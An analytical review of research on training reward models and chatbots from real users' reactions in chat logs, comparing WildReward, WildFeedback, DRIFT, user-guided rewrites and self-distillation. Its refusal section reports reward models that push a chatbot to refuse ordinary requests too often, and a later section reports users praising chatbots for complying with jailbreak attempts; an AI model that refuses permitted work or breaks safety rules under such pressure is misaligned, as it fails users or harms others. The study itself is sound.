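Peng and colleagues trained versions of the model with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters and compared them with eight reward models trained mainly on annotated preference pairs. Two of the reward models had 70 billion parameters. Most of the benchmarks used for the comparison test whether a model scores the better of two responses higher. Accuracy on these benchmarks may not show how well a model predicts real users' reactions.

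| Benchmark | WildReward-8B | Range of the eight others |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 84.8–95.1% |
| RM-Bench Easy | 83.5% | 70.5–92.2% |
| RM-Bench Normal | 78.4% | 71.5–80.0% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 69.7% | 42.1–62.8% |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5% | 59.2–64.6% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 60.6–64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 59.7–70.2% |

WildReward's worst result relative to the eight models trained on annotated pairs was on RewardBench, where seven of them beat it. Its best result was on RM-Bench Hard, in which the worse response has the more appealing style. Three of the eight models scored below 50% there, which is worse than chance.

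Peng and colleagues attribute this to users complaining about answers that are long and wrong. Chang and colleagues found some related evidence in mouse and gaze data. Length is often the most important feature in standard reward models, but it mattered much less than reading behaviour in theirs. However, WildReward also started from Qwen3, a newer language model than the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models behind several of its competitors. None of the eight comparisons includes the same Qwen3 model trained on annotated pairs, so they can't separate the effect of the users from the effect of the base model.

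WildReward is also well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. Peng and colleagues converted the gap between two responses' scores into a probability that the higher-scoring one was better. On average, these probabilities differed from the actual accuracy by 2.76 percentage points, compared with 8.81 for ArmoRM, another reward model. When they kept only pairs with a gap of more than 0.2, about half of them, accuracy rose to 87%. A developer could use WildReward for pairs with a large gap and send the rest to a stronger model or a person.

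The model's calibration may come more from ordinal regression than from user data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* identifies uncalibrated scores as a general weakness of conventional reward models, and proposes to fix this by learning a probability distribution over quality levels from preference data.

The test closest to WildReward's purpose used 948 held-out WildChat responses, each labelled with a positive or negative reaction. Peng and colleagues measured how often each model scored a randomly chosen response with a positive reaction higher than one with a negative reaction. WildReward did much better than the conventional models. But the test put those models at a disadvantage, because they were trained to compare responses to the same prompt and it compares responses to different prompts.

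The test set also leaves out some of what users wanted. Two of the researchers read about 1,000 examples and removed any where either of them thought the user's complaint reflected personal preference rather than a poor response. They might well have removed the complaint about the 900-word chili recipe. The test therefore measures whether WildReward can predict complaints that the researchers considered fair.

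To test whether more users help, Peng and colleagues built pairs of training sets of equal size, one with ten times as many distinct users as the other. At every size, the set with more users produced the better reward model. The researchers attribute this to more robust feedback from a wider range of people. But more users probably also bring more varied requests, which could improve a reward model even if everyone reacted the same way.

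Finally, they used WildReward to train a chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The chatbot wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts during training, and the ones WildReward scored highest and lowest became a preference pair for DPO. The chatbot's average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM scored the responses instead. The largest gains came on two benchmarks of open-ended writing, which Peng and colleagues take as a sign that WildReward captures authentic human preferences. However, GPT-4o mini judged both benchmarks, not users. When the chatbot wrote all its responses before training began, the average reached only 58.6.

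### Complaints about refusals

The 572 corrected labels were about 0.3% of the data, but they had a very large effect. Peng and colleagues retrained the 4B model without each of their two repairs and tested it on the safety part of RM-Bench, which has one set of harmful requests, where refusing is the better response, and one set of ordinary requests, where answering is better.

| Training data | Prefers proper refusals | Prefers proper answers |
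|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the refusal corrections | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without the recovered positives | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Without the corrections, the model learned to rate almost any answer above a refusal. This fits the logs, in which users complain when a chatbot turns them down. The model then did almost perfectly on ordinary requests and very badly on harmful ones.

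Peng and colleagues concentrate on the fall from 90.4% to 28.5%, but the other column shows a drawback of the corrections. With them, the model preferred a refusal to a proper answer for 28% of ordinary requests, compared with 3% without them. A chatbot trained on those scores could become too cautious. The corrections are still worthwhile overall, since the average of the two columns is 81% with them and 63% without.

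Just 572 corrected labels probably have so much influence because justified refusals are rare in the data and almost all the reactions to them are complaints. The corrections may be most of the evidence in the training data that a refusal can be good. The recovered positives also changed the results by more than 20 points, although they were not chosen with refusals in mind, so a reward model's scores for refusals seem to be very sensitive to small changes in the data.

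These complaints, which Peng and colleagues call noise, accurately record what users preferred, so correcting them makes WildReward worse at predicting those users' reactions. The correction also depends on what gpt-oss-120b classifies as harmful. Its instructions list sexual content as an example of harm, so it could overrule a novelist's complaint that the chatbot wouldn't write a love scene.

### Did WildReward learn from users or from the labelling model?

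Every label used to train WildReward passed through gpt-oss-120b, a language model that can already recognize helpful answers well. If its assessment of the responses influenced the labels, WildReward may have learned partly from that assessment.

This could happen in practice because the prompt let gpt-oss-120b settle unclear cases by judging the response itself. Judging by the label counts, the effect could be large. In their first count, Peng and colleagues found 17 negatives for every positive. At that ratio, the final dataset's roughly 131,000 negative labels would go with fewer than 8,000 positive ones, but it has about 55,000.

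About 12,000 of the extra positives were recovered from neutral messages. The other 35,000 or so came from users who showed interest without giving thanks, or from the labelling model's assessment of the response. Peng and colleagues don't separate the two.

The benchmark results fit either explanation. WildReward-8B ranked first of the nine models on PPE's test of correctness but fifth on its test of human preferences. This is unexpected for a model that learned mainly what people like, though the people behind the PPE preferences are not the users of WildChat. The benefit of having more users suggests that the model did learn what people like, since the labelling model stayed the same, but the variety of requests could also explain that benefit.

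A fairly simple experiment would help show how much the users' follow-up messages add. Researchers could ask gpt-oss-120b to grade the same 186,000 responses without seeing those messages, train a second reward model on the grades, and compare the two models. If the second did as well, the messages would have added little. Peng and colleagues report no such comparison.

There is reason to expect the messages to add information, because language models are often poor at guessing what a particular user wanted. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four LLM judges predicted whether people would be satisfied with parts of research reports tailored to them, and were no more accurate than always giving the most common answer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) likewise found that an LLM judge often failed to prefer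 a response that had fixed a user's complaint over one that had not.

Users' own ratings would provide a more independent test than labels from another language model. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) includes such a test for simulated users, which are models trained to behave like users and rate responses. Its main results on WildChat rely on an LLM judge's estimates of what users would have said, so it adds 909 conversations about mathematics and document writing that the participants had rated themselves. The trained simulators' ratings matched the participants' ratings better than the ratings from models that were only prompted.

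## How can users' corrections train a chatbot directly?

A reward model reduces each complaint to a number and loses most of what the user wrote. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether water is wet and tells the chatbot to answer YES or NO. The chatbot replies "YES, water is wet", and the user writes back "I said YES or NO only". WildReward's labelling scheme would give the chatbot's reply a 2 out of 4, which doesn't show that the first word was right and the other three were unwanted.

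Four methods try to use the extra information in a user's correction. *WildFeedback*, DRIFT (Wang, Li and colleagues) and the user-guided rewrites of Jin and colleagues all turn the complaint into a preference pair and train the chatbot on it with DPO. Self-distillation, from Kleine Buening and colleagues, adjusts the probability of each word in the original answer, so it doesn't need a second answer.

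### Writing the missing half of a preference pair

A complaint identifies a rejected answer, but DPO also needs a preferred one, which GPT-4 writes in *WildFeedback*. GPT-4 finds the user's original request in the conversation and summarises the preferences that the user's feedback reveals. For the water question, the summary might be "The user wants only the word YES or NO". GPT-4 then answers the request again with a system prompt (standing instructions given before a conversation) that contains this summary and says that the response should be safe. If GPT-4 answers "YES", that becomes the preferred answer, and the logged "YES, water is wet" becomes the rejected one.

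The training prompt stops just before the disputed answer, so it contains neither the complaint nor the summary. This makes sense for the water question, where the user had already stated the rule, but less sense for the chili recipe, where the user asked for a short version only afterwards.

GPT-4 also has to find the complaints, and it misses many. When annotators checked its labels on 50 conversations, 83% of the messages it marked as dissatisfied were labeled correctly, but it found only 48% of the dissatisfied messages. This helps explain why the dataset contains so few dissatisfied conversations.

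*WildFeedback* also has an on-policy version, in which the chatbot being trained writes both answers. It writes the rejected answer from the conversation alone and the preferred answer with the summary in its system prompt. Smaller models followed the summaries less reliably than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 compared the two answers in a sample of 500 pairs, using the user's preferences as a checklist. It chose the intended answer in over 70% of the pairs GPT-4 had written, but in only about half of those from smaller models. *WildFeedback* removed the on-policy pairs that failed this test and kept all the GPT-4 pairs. The test is rough, since GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 57% of the time, though the annotators agreed with each other only 63% of the time.

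The chatbot writes user-guided rewrites itself, so they don't require a stronger model. Jin and colleagues give the chatbot its original answer and the user's complaint, and ask for a revision. They instruct it not to mention the feedback, not to make the answer much longer unless the user asked for that, and to stay within safety guidelines whatever the user says. They use the revision as the preferred answer in training and the original as the rejected one. The training prompt also includes a persona, a short summary of that user's preferences.

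Revisions can be worse than the originals, so Jin and colleagues score each pair with an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, and drop it if the revision scores lower than the original. They also drop a pair if the original scores very low, if the two scores differ by more than 1, or if the original is shorter than 1,878 (probably characters). They reason that short answers tend to come from unclear prompts, and large score gaps from prompts with several possible meanings.

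The filter would discard the pair containing "YES, water is wet" because that text is far too short, even though the request and the complaint are both clear. The 900-word chili recipe would pass the length test. A chatbot trained on the filtered pairs therefore learns from complaints about long answers but from almost no requests for a single word.

DRIFT builds each pair by using the logged answer as the rejected one and having the chatbot in training write the preferred one after seeing the complaint and an instruction to improve. This requires neither a stronger model nor a reward model. After a round of DPO, the updated chatbot writes new preferred answers to the same requests, and training continues with those. DRIFT doesn't check that the new answers are better, so it would treat "YES, because water molecules cling to surfaces" as the preferred answer if the chatbot wrote it.

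Wang, Li and colleagues replace only the preferred answers because of a weakness in methods where a chatbot writes both halves of the pair. The size of a DPO update on one pair is

β · σ(−s) · ‖∇ log π(y⁺) − ∇ log π(y⁻)‖

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and s is the reward gap that the chatbot already gives them. The middle factor is 0.5 when the gap is zero and about 0.05 when it is 3.0, so pairs that the chatbot has already learned have little effect. The last factor measures how differently the chatbot's parameters would have to change to make each answer more likely. It shrinks as the two answers become alike, which tends to happen when one improving chatbot writes both. An old answer that a real user disliked should stay different from the new ones.

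They prove that under certain conditions the updates don't fade away and the chatbot's true quality rises. However, the proof assumes that the new answer really is better in some fixed share of pairs and that learning from those pairs moves the chatbot towards higher quality, which is much of what one would want to prove.

### Comparing each word before and after the complaint

Self-distillation relies on the fact that a language model can often correct its answer once it has the user's complaint. Kleine Buening and colleagues run the original answer through the model twice. The first time, the model has only the conversation up to that answer. The second time, the prompt also contains the complaint, introduced as a future message from the user that should guide the answer. The model doesn't write anything new. It only calculates how probable each token (a word or piece of a word) of the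 original answer is in the two cases. The training signal for token i is the log-ratio

A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

where x is the conversation, o is the user's follow-up message, y_i is the token, and y_<i is the part of the answer before it.

Suppose the model gives a comma after "YES" a probability of 0.40, which falls to 0.10 when the complaint is in the prompt. The log-ratio is log(0.10 / 0.40), or about −1.39, so training makes the comma less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.60 to 0.90, its log-ratio is about +0.41, so training makes it more likely. The comma's lost probability goes to other continuations, including ending the answer after "YES". Each update is small, so one complaint doesn't lower the comma's probability all the way to 0.10.

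Averaged over the model's own answers, these updates amount to training the model to imitate the version of itself that is given the user's complaint. The method takes its name from distillation, which means training one model to imitate another.

Self-distillation also doesn't need a separate step to sort complaints from other messages. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an email to a teammate and then asks what 27 times 4 is. The second message is unrelated to the email, so the log-ratios are close to zero and the model hardly changes. When a user instead asks for the email in a formal tone, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get strongly negative log-ratios. Training on that request could be a mistake in a chatbot for the general public, because the user may have wanted only this one email to be formal.

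Kleine Buening and colleagues connect the method to the usual aim of maximising a user's latent reward, r. They make two assumptions:

p(o | x, y) ∝ p(o | x) · exp(r(x, y, o))

π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) · p(o | x, y)

The first assumption is that users are more likely to send a message the more reward it brings them in the rest of the conversation. The second is that a model that receives the message revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, as if inferring which answer the user was replying to. If r(x, y) is the average of r(x, y, o) over the messages a user might send, the average log-ratio of a whole answer equals r(x, y) − log Z(x, y), where Z is a normalising term. Raising the log-ratio then raises the user's reward, apart from the effect of Z. In DPO, the corresponding term cancels when two answers are compared, but here Z depends on the answer, so it doesn't cancel.

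The Bayesian assumption also fits the water example badly. A user is likely to write "I said YES or NO only" after "YES, water is wet" and very unlikely to write it after "YES". By Bayes' rule, the complaint is evidence that the answer was "YES, water is wet", so the model should make that answer more probable. For self-distillation to work, the complaint must make that answer less probable. It does so because the prompt presents the complaint as guidance for a better answer, and language models usually follow such guidance. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe their assumptions as clearly idealised and offer the result as an interpretation, so the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

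### How much the chatbots improved

All four methods have results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions on which an LLM judge compares a chatbot's answers with a reference model's. LLM judges tend to favour long answers, so the table gives the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for this. The last column gives the result of the closest comparison run that didn't use complaints. The base models differ, so the rows don't show which method is best.

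| Method | Training data | Base model | Before | After | Without complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WildFeedback*, GPT-4 version | 20,281 pairs | Phi 3 mini | 24.3% | 34.9% | 32.5% |
| User-guided rewrites | WildChat conversations of 1,268 users | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.9% | 35.2% | 34.7% |
| DRIFT, two rounds | About 11,000 disliked answers | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.7% | 42.7% | Not reported |
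| Self-distillation | 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback | Qwen3-4B | 37.9% | 46.1% | None |

*WildFeedback* was compared with UltraFeedback, a dataset built without chatbot users. GPT-4 wrote two answers to each of 20,000 prompts and picked the better one. Training on these answers raised Phi 3's score by 8.2 points, compared with 10.6 for WildFeedback, so most of the improvement probably came from GPT-4's answers. WildFeedback was also 2.0 points ahead with Llama 3, but 1.2 points behind with Qwen 2. The on-policy version of WildFeedback beat its UltraFeedback counterpart with all three models, by 1.3 to 4.3 points. The prompts may explain part of these leads, since WildFeedback's come from real conversations and UltraFeedback's come from instruction datasets.

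For a more precise comparison, Jin and colleagues repeated their whole procedure without showing the chatbot its earlier answer or the complaint, so it just answered the request again. This version did almost as well as the full method on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical prompts, the score rose from 21.3 to 50.0 with this version and to 51.2 with the full method.

The complaints made more difference in a test based on real users' histories. An LLM judge compared the chatbot's answers with ChatGPT's original ones in held-out conversations from 100 WildChat users, taking each user's persona into account. Training raised the chatbot's win rate from 32.5% to 46.3% without the complaints and to 52.0% with them, so the complaints account for a little under a third of the gain. Ten people each rated 50 answers and preferred the trained chatbot to the original one 72.6%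 of the time, but they had not made the requests themselves.

Much of this improvement depends on the filter. Without it, training on user-guided rewrites gained only 2.5 points in the test on users' histories. This result is relevant to the wider dispute over how noisy users' reactions are. Training on an ordinary reward model's scores can also work better than training on complaints on standard benchmarks. Jin and colleagues trained the same chatbot this way, without complaints or personas, and it reached 77.0% on AlpacaEval, but it did worse on the users' histories than the chatbot trained on user-guided rewrites.

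They also tried the method on reasoning, using the 10,000 simulated corrections of mathematical solutions. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, even though the simulated users never explained how to fix a mistake. This experiment had no comparison run without the corrections.

Wang, Li and colleagues report DRIFT's gains as two different kinds of percentage. The 6.23% gain on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from WildChat, is relative, since the score rose 3.03 points, from 48.66 to 51.69. The 8.95% gain on AlpacaEval is in percentage points, with the raw win rate rising from 37.69% to 46.64%. With the correction for length, that gain is 3.0 points. The trained chatbot's answers on WildBench were about 10% longer than before, and longer answers probably helped its raw win rate on AlpacaEval.

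Before the first round, Wang, Li and colleagues also trained the chatbot on 491 natural preference pairs, from conversations in which a user complained and then approved of the revised answer. This step accounted for 2.3 of the 3.0 length-controlled points gained, but only 0.45 of the 3.03 points gained on WildBench.

DRIFT did clearly better than two similar methods on WildBench. SPIN, which trains the chatbot to favor logged answers that users liked over its own, lowered the score to 37.86. Iterative DPO, in which the chatbot writes both answers in each training pair, lowered it to 46.17. DRIFT's score reached 52.47 in the fourth round of training and fell to 51.22 in the fifth. With another base model, Gemma-3-12B, the score rose by about one point in the first round and fell by almost as much in the second.

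Self-distillation had mixed effects on Qwen3-4B. Its AlpacaEval score rose by 8.2 points, but its score on the hard prompts of ArenaHard-v2, which test mathematics and coding, fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Kleine Buening and colleagues call this a mild decrease of 1.2%, but it is a drop of 1.2 percentage points, or 13% of the original score. They suggest that smaller models are worse at interpreting follow-up messages. The larger Qwen3-8B improved on all five of their main tests, including the hard prompts, where its score rose from 14.0 to 15.5. Two versions of Olmo3-7B, another open model, improved slightly or stayed the same.

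IFEval checks whether a chatbot obeys instructions such as a required format, so it comes closest to testing what a model learns from corrections like "I said YES or NO only". The four models' scores on it rose by 0.2 to 1.3 points. These gains are small for a method that learns from corrections, although all four models already scored above 80%.

The paper tests only one other training method, supervised fine-tuning, which trains the chatbot to copy the logged answers. It cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9%. Simple copying therefore doesn't explain the gains, but supervised fine-tuning is an easy method to beat. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) makes a broader comparison across four test settings. Self-distillation beat the untrained model in three of them and scored 4.6 points below it in the fourth, while DPO scored below the untrained model in all four. That paper's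 own method, which learns selectively from users' messages, scored highest in every setting.

### Complaints about another model's answers

Researchers use WildChat's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 conversations to train Llama, Qwen and other models. These logs are off-policy data, meaning that a different model wrote the responses. This is a problem because the chatbot in training may not make the mistakes that users complained about. For example, if Qwen3 would have answered only "YES", it has nothing to learn from a complaint about the extra words in "YES, water is wet".

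Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that off-policy data bias their method. In principle, they could correct for this by weighting each logged answer by the new model's probability of writing it, divided by the original model's probability. If GPT-3.5 gave "YES, water is wet" a probability of 0.50 and Qwen3 gave it 0.05, the complaint would count for a tenth as much. But WildChat doesn't contain GPT-3.5's probabilities, and estimating them with a model trained on the logged answers made no meaningful difference in early experiments.

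The problem may be more serious for DRIFT. In every pair, an older ChatGPT model wrote the rejected answer and the chatbot in training wrote the preferred one. DPO can fit such pairs by making the chatbot write less like the older model, whatever the user disliked. Two results from Wang, Li and colleagues suggest this may happen. When the chatbot wrote the preferred answers without seeing the complaint, it still scored 51.04 on WildBench, against 51.69 for the full method. When they replaced the users' complaints with UltraFeedback's synthetic ratings, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 59.27, slightly higher than its 58.30 with real complaints.

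They take these results as evidence that the pairing itself raises scores, and does so on different kinds of data. That may be right, but it would mean that what users wrote matters little. A useful test would pair the chatbot's new answers with logged answers that nobody complained about. If scores rose just as much, DRIFT would not be learning from users' dissatisfaction.

Researchers can avoid off-policy answers by having the new model write its own, but the user's complaint may not apply to the new answer. Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages from WildChat and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write all the chatbot's turns, because they didn't want to train Llama on the output of OpenAI's models. If Llama answers the water question with "YES", the user's next message is still "I said YES or NO only", and Llama has to revise an answer that was already correct.

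The length filter would remove that pair, but not longer ones. If Llama wrote 2,300 words for the user who wanted a 2,000-word essay, the complaint about the length would be wrong, and a rewrite that followed it would make the essay even longer. The step that labels complaints can't detect this mismatch, because its prompt contains only the user's messages. Llama received the surrounding conversation when it filled in each turn, which may have made some answers fit better. But Jin and colleagues don't report how often the complaints still applied. Such mismatches could be one reason their method needs such heavy filtering.

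The on-policy version of *WildFeedback* has the same weakness, since the new model's rejected answer may already do what the user wanted. The checklist test should remove many of these pairs, because neither answer is clearly better when both do what the user wanted. Between 9,194 and 11,509 pairs remained for each model, compared with 20,281 in the GPT-4 version. The evidence is split on which version trains better. Phi 3 and Llama 3 scored higher on AlpacaEval with GPT-4's pairs, while Qwen 2 scored higher with its own.

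If people used the chatbot while it was learning, they would be reacting to its own answers, which would eliminate both off-policy answers and mismatched complaints. Jin and colleagues expect major gains from this setup but have not tried it. Kleine Buening and colleagues tried it with simulated users. Qwen3-4B wrote summaries, and Qwen3-8B simulated a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. The trained model's summaries won more than 85% of comparisons with the original model's after 50 interactions, and more than 95% after 200. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. But Qwen3-8B also judged the comparisons, and when simulating the user, it was told to comment on how well each answer matched its preferences, which real users seldom do.

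## Are users' written reactions a useful training signal or mostly noise?

Complaints added little to some of the training gains above, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued in 2024 that users' messages are worth training on. They fine-tuned three open models on 8,448 logged answers that users had reacted to positively, and a human rater preferred the fine-tuned models to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. However, the originals had never been trained to chat, so training on almost any chatbot answers would have helped. When the largest model was trained on randomly chosen answers instead, GPT-4 preferred it to the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the version trained on praised answers.

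In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of users' complaints can improve a model beyond knowing that users were unhappy. Their results were mixed, and they concluded that user feedback is a noisy training signal. In 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that the feedback is good and that the usual ways of measuring its effect are biased against it.

### Which prompts draw praise and complaints

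Liu and colleagues labelled every user message in 109 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Feedback was more common later in a conversation. In the LMSYS conversations, it appeared in 43 of 74 second messages and in 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards. These rates overstate how common feedback is in ordinary logs, because the LMSYS conversations were ones in which earlier annotators had already found feedback.

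Praise is a risky training signal. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and when the researchers read them, they found users praising the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. Many of these prompts in the LMSYS data were attempts at jailbreaking, or getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, and users praised the chatbot to keep it going. A developer who rewards praised answers would therefore reward some answers that break the safety rules.

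Refusals account for few of the complaints. They made up less than 3% of responses in every group, and were about as common among responses that drew complaints as among random ones. So the unjustified complaints about refusals that Peng and colleagues corrected are a rare kind of noise, even though they had a large effect on WildReward.

Liu and colleagues also checked each prompt for seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and creativity. In LMSYS, random prompts had 31% of these qualities on average, prompts that led to complaints had 23%, and prompts that led to praise had 18%. In WildChat, the averages were nearly the same for random prompts (31%), those that led to complaints (32%) and those that led to praise (33%). Liu and colleagues suggest that WildChat's users may be praising good answers to concrete, challenging prompts. Their breakdown doesn't fit this well, because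 the praised prompts were less often specific than random ones (17% against 24%) and far more often creative (55% against 24%). Many of these users may just have been enjoying a story.

A workshop version of the work, *Implicit User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, concludes that the usefulness of feedback depends largely on the quality of the user's first prompt. The conference version's abstract omits this. The training experiments didn't separate good prompts from poor ones, so they can't support the claim.

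### Training with and without the content of complaints

To test whether the content of a complaint helps, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write two new answers to each request that had led to a complaint. It wrote the first from the request alone and the second from the request, the old answer and the complaint. For the chili request, the first would probably be another full recipe and the second a short one.

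A reward model then compared the two answers. On LMSYS, the answer informed by the complaint won only 19% of the time when the reward model was given just the original request, and 48% when it was also given the complaint. On WildChat, the figures were 9% and 44%. The low figures are unsurprising, since a request for chili doesn't show that this user wants a short recipe. The higher figures are stronger evidence against the value of feedback, because the informed answers had no advantage even when the reward model was given the complaint.

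Liu and colleagues next fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 new answers of each kind. They also trained on GPT-4o mini's answers to randomly chosen requests. GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench.

| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
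|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS, random requests | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, complaint hidden | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, complaint shown | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

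Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from copying GPT-4o mini's answers, regardless of which requests it answered. Showing GPT-4o mini the complaints raised the MT-Bench score in three of the four cases, by 0.15 to 0.55, but lowered the WildBench score in all four, by 4 to 20 points. On WildBench, choosing requests that had led to complaints, without showing the complaints, never beat choosing requests at random.

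Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. Targeted corrections may help with easy questions but not hard ones, or the training may teach a model to guess at wishes the user hasn't stated, which does harm when the request is already complete. WildBench's questions leave less to guess because they average 499 tokens, compared with 92 for MT-Bench's. The second explanation seems more likely because it accounts for a fall in the scores, not just a lack of improvement. For example, a model that has learned to answer "chili recipe" with 150 words may cut short its answer to someone who carefully asked for a full menu.

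Vicuna was also trained with KTO, a method that uses answers marked good or bad without needing pairs. This training used only whether the user's reaction was positive or negative and ignored its content. Vicuna's WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data.

However, some of the noise probably came from the labelling. GPT-4o mini also decided which messages were complaints, and in the fully annotated conversations, only 30% of the messages it marked as negative were negative according to the annotators. In a simpler test of whether a message contained any feedback at all, 61% of the messages it picked out did. If a "complaint" is really a new question, rewriting the answer to address it is likely to make the answer worse.

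### Planted errors and real complaints

Don-Yehiya and colleagues begin their reply with errors whose correct fix is known. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult prompts, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each by swapping a cause and its effect, deleting a crucial detail, replacing a name or number with a wrong one, or reversing a piece of logic. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive users is missing a few words and deletes all users instead. Annotators checked 64 of the altered answers and found that 92% were wrong.

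Gemini also wrote a short, casual user message explaining how to fix each error. Gemini 3 Flash (the large model) and Qwen3-8B (the small one) then revised the faulty answers with and without this message. Because both revisions started from the faulty answer, this comparison isolates the message's effect better than Liu and colleagues' comparison, in which the model that wasn't given the user's message wasn't given the old answer either. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision had fixed the problem.

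For the test on real logs, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used 1,000 complaints from English conversations in ShareLM. They kept only complaints that a language model classified as applying to anyone asking the same question. The models revised the logged answers in the same two ways, and the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge whether each revision addressed the user's complaint.

| | Large model | Small model |
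|---|---|---|
| Planted errors fixed, without and with feedback | 86% and 96% | 49% and 81% |
| Real complaints addressed, without and with feedback | 70% and 89% | 26% and 53% |

(For the small model on planted errors, the paper's main text instead gives 43% and 78%.) Feedback helped in every case, and detailed feedback helped most. On planted errors, the small model's success rate rose by 32 percentage points when the message explained the fix, by 17 when it only identified the problem, and by 10 when it contained little more than "wrong". A method such as KTO therefore discards much of the useful information in a complaint, because it keeps only the fact that the user complained.

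### Why LLM judges preferred the other answer

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the better of the two revisions, without showing it the feedback. On the real logs, it chose the revision the large model wrote without the feedback in 55% of cases and the one written with it in 33%, with the rest tied. This agrees with what Liu and colleagues found.

When both revisions fix the problem, the judge can rightly prefer the uninformed one if it is better written. So Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked only at cases where only the informed revision fixed the problem. On real logs, the judge preferred the informed revision in 34% of 215 such cases for the large model and in 54% of 274 for the small one. On planted errors, the figures were 55% and 81%.

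Their explanation is that a language model is bad at recognising fixes it couldn't have made itself. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge the small model's revisions. Gemini chose the correct revision 88% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error unaided, but 72% when it had needed feedback. A theoretical result in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* also suggests this weakness is hard to correct. When a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing its bias can cut the number of correct labels needed by more than half.

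Style seems to matter as well. Uninformed revisions contained more changes of tone and formatting than informed ones, which contained more changes of substance. When the judge compared o3's original answers with the altered versions, it preferred the originals at least 96% of the time. It can therefore detect most of the planted errors when nothing else differs between the texts, but it has trouble when the wrong answer has been polished. This makes "can not detect", in the paper's title, sound too strong.

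### Weaknesses in the reply

The results on real logs are much less reliable than those on planted errors. On real logs, a revision counted as a success if it addressed the user's complaint, which favours revisions written by a model that had read the complaint. Complaints about planted errors are correct by design, but a real user may be mistaken, like the one who misremembered asking for more than 2,000 words. A revision that followed a mistaken correction would still count as a success. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is only an approximation on real data.

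Annotators and the judge agreed closely on whether a revision had addressed the feedback when the errors were planted (kappa 0.81), but only weakly when the complaints were real (0.24). This affects the 34% and 54% figures most, because each case in those groups depends on two of these verdicts. Selecting pairs in which one revision passed and the other failed will also select many pairs in which one verdict was wrong. In some of those cases, the judge that preferred the uninformed revision may have been right.

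Unlike the judge that checked for fixes, the judge that chose between revisions didn't see the complaint. In the comparisons by Liu and colleagues, showing the complaint to the reward model removed most of the informed answers' disadvantage. Don-Yehiya and colleagues don't report repeating their comparison with the complaint visible. Hiding the complaint matters less for factual errors, which a good judge should notice anyway.

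The planted errors avoid these problems, but a strong judge still failed to prefer the corrected answer in 45% of the large model's cases. This is good evidence that LLM judges can miss the benefit of feedback, but it doesn't show that such misses explain the results on WildBench. GPT-4 judged both WildBench and MT-Bench in that study, and on MT-Bench it usually scored the models trained with complaints higher.

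Don-Yehiya and colleagues also did not train any models. They expect their findings to hold in training, but it is easier for a model to fix an answer after reading a complaint than to learn from the complaint how to answer other people's questions.

### Complaints that apply to everyone

Some complaints are about faults that would matter to anyone who asked the same question, while others reflect one user's taste or circumstances. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. Training a general chatbot on that correction would teach it to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them.

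Their filter classed only 47.9% of the real complaints as applying to everyone. A human annotator reviewed 165 of its decisions and agreed with 86% of them. The filter's instructions list "Make it shorter" as a subjective request, so it should remove the complaint about the 900-word chili recipe and keep one about the missing boiling step. This is sensible for a single complaint, but if nine in ten people who asked for a chili recipe complained about the length, a shorter recipe would be a better default. A filter that processes each complaint separately can't detect that pattern.

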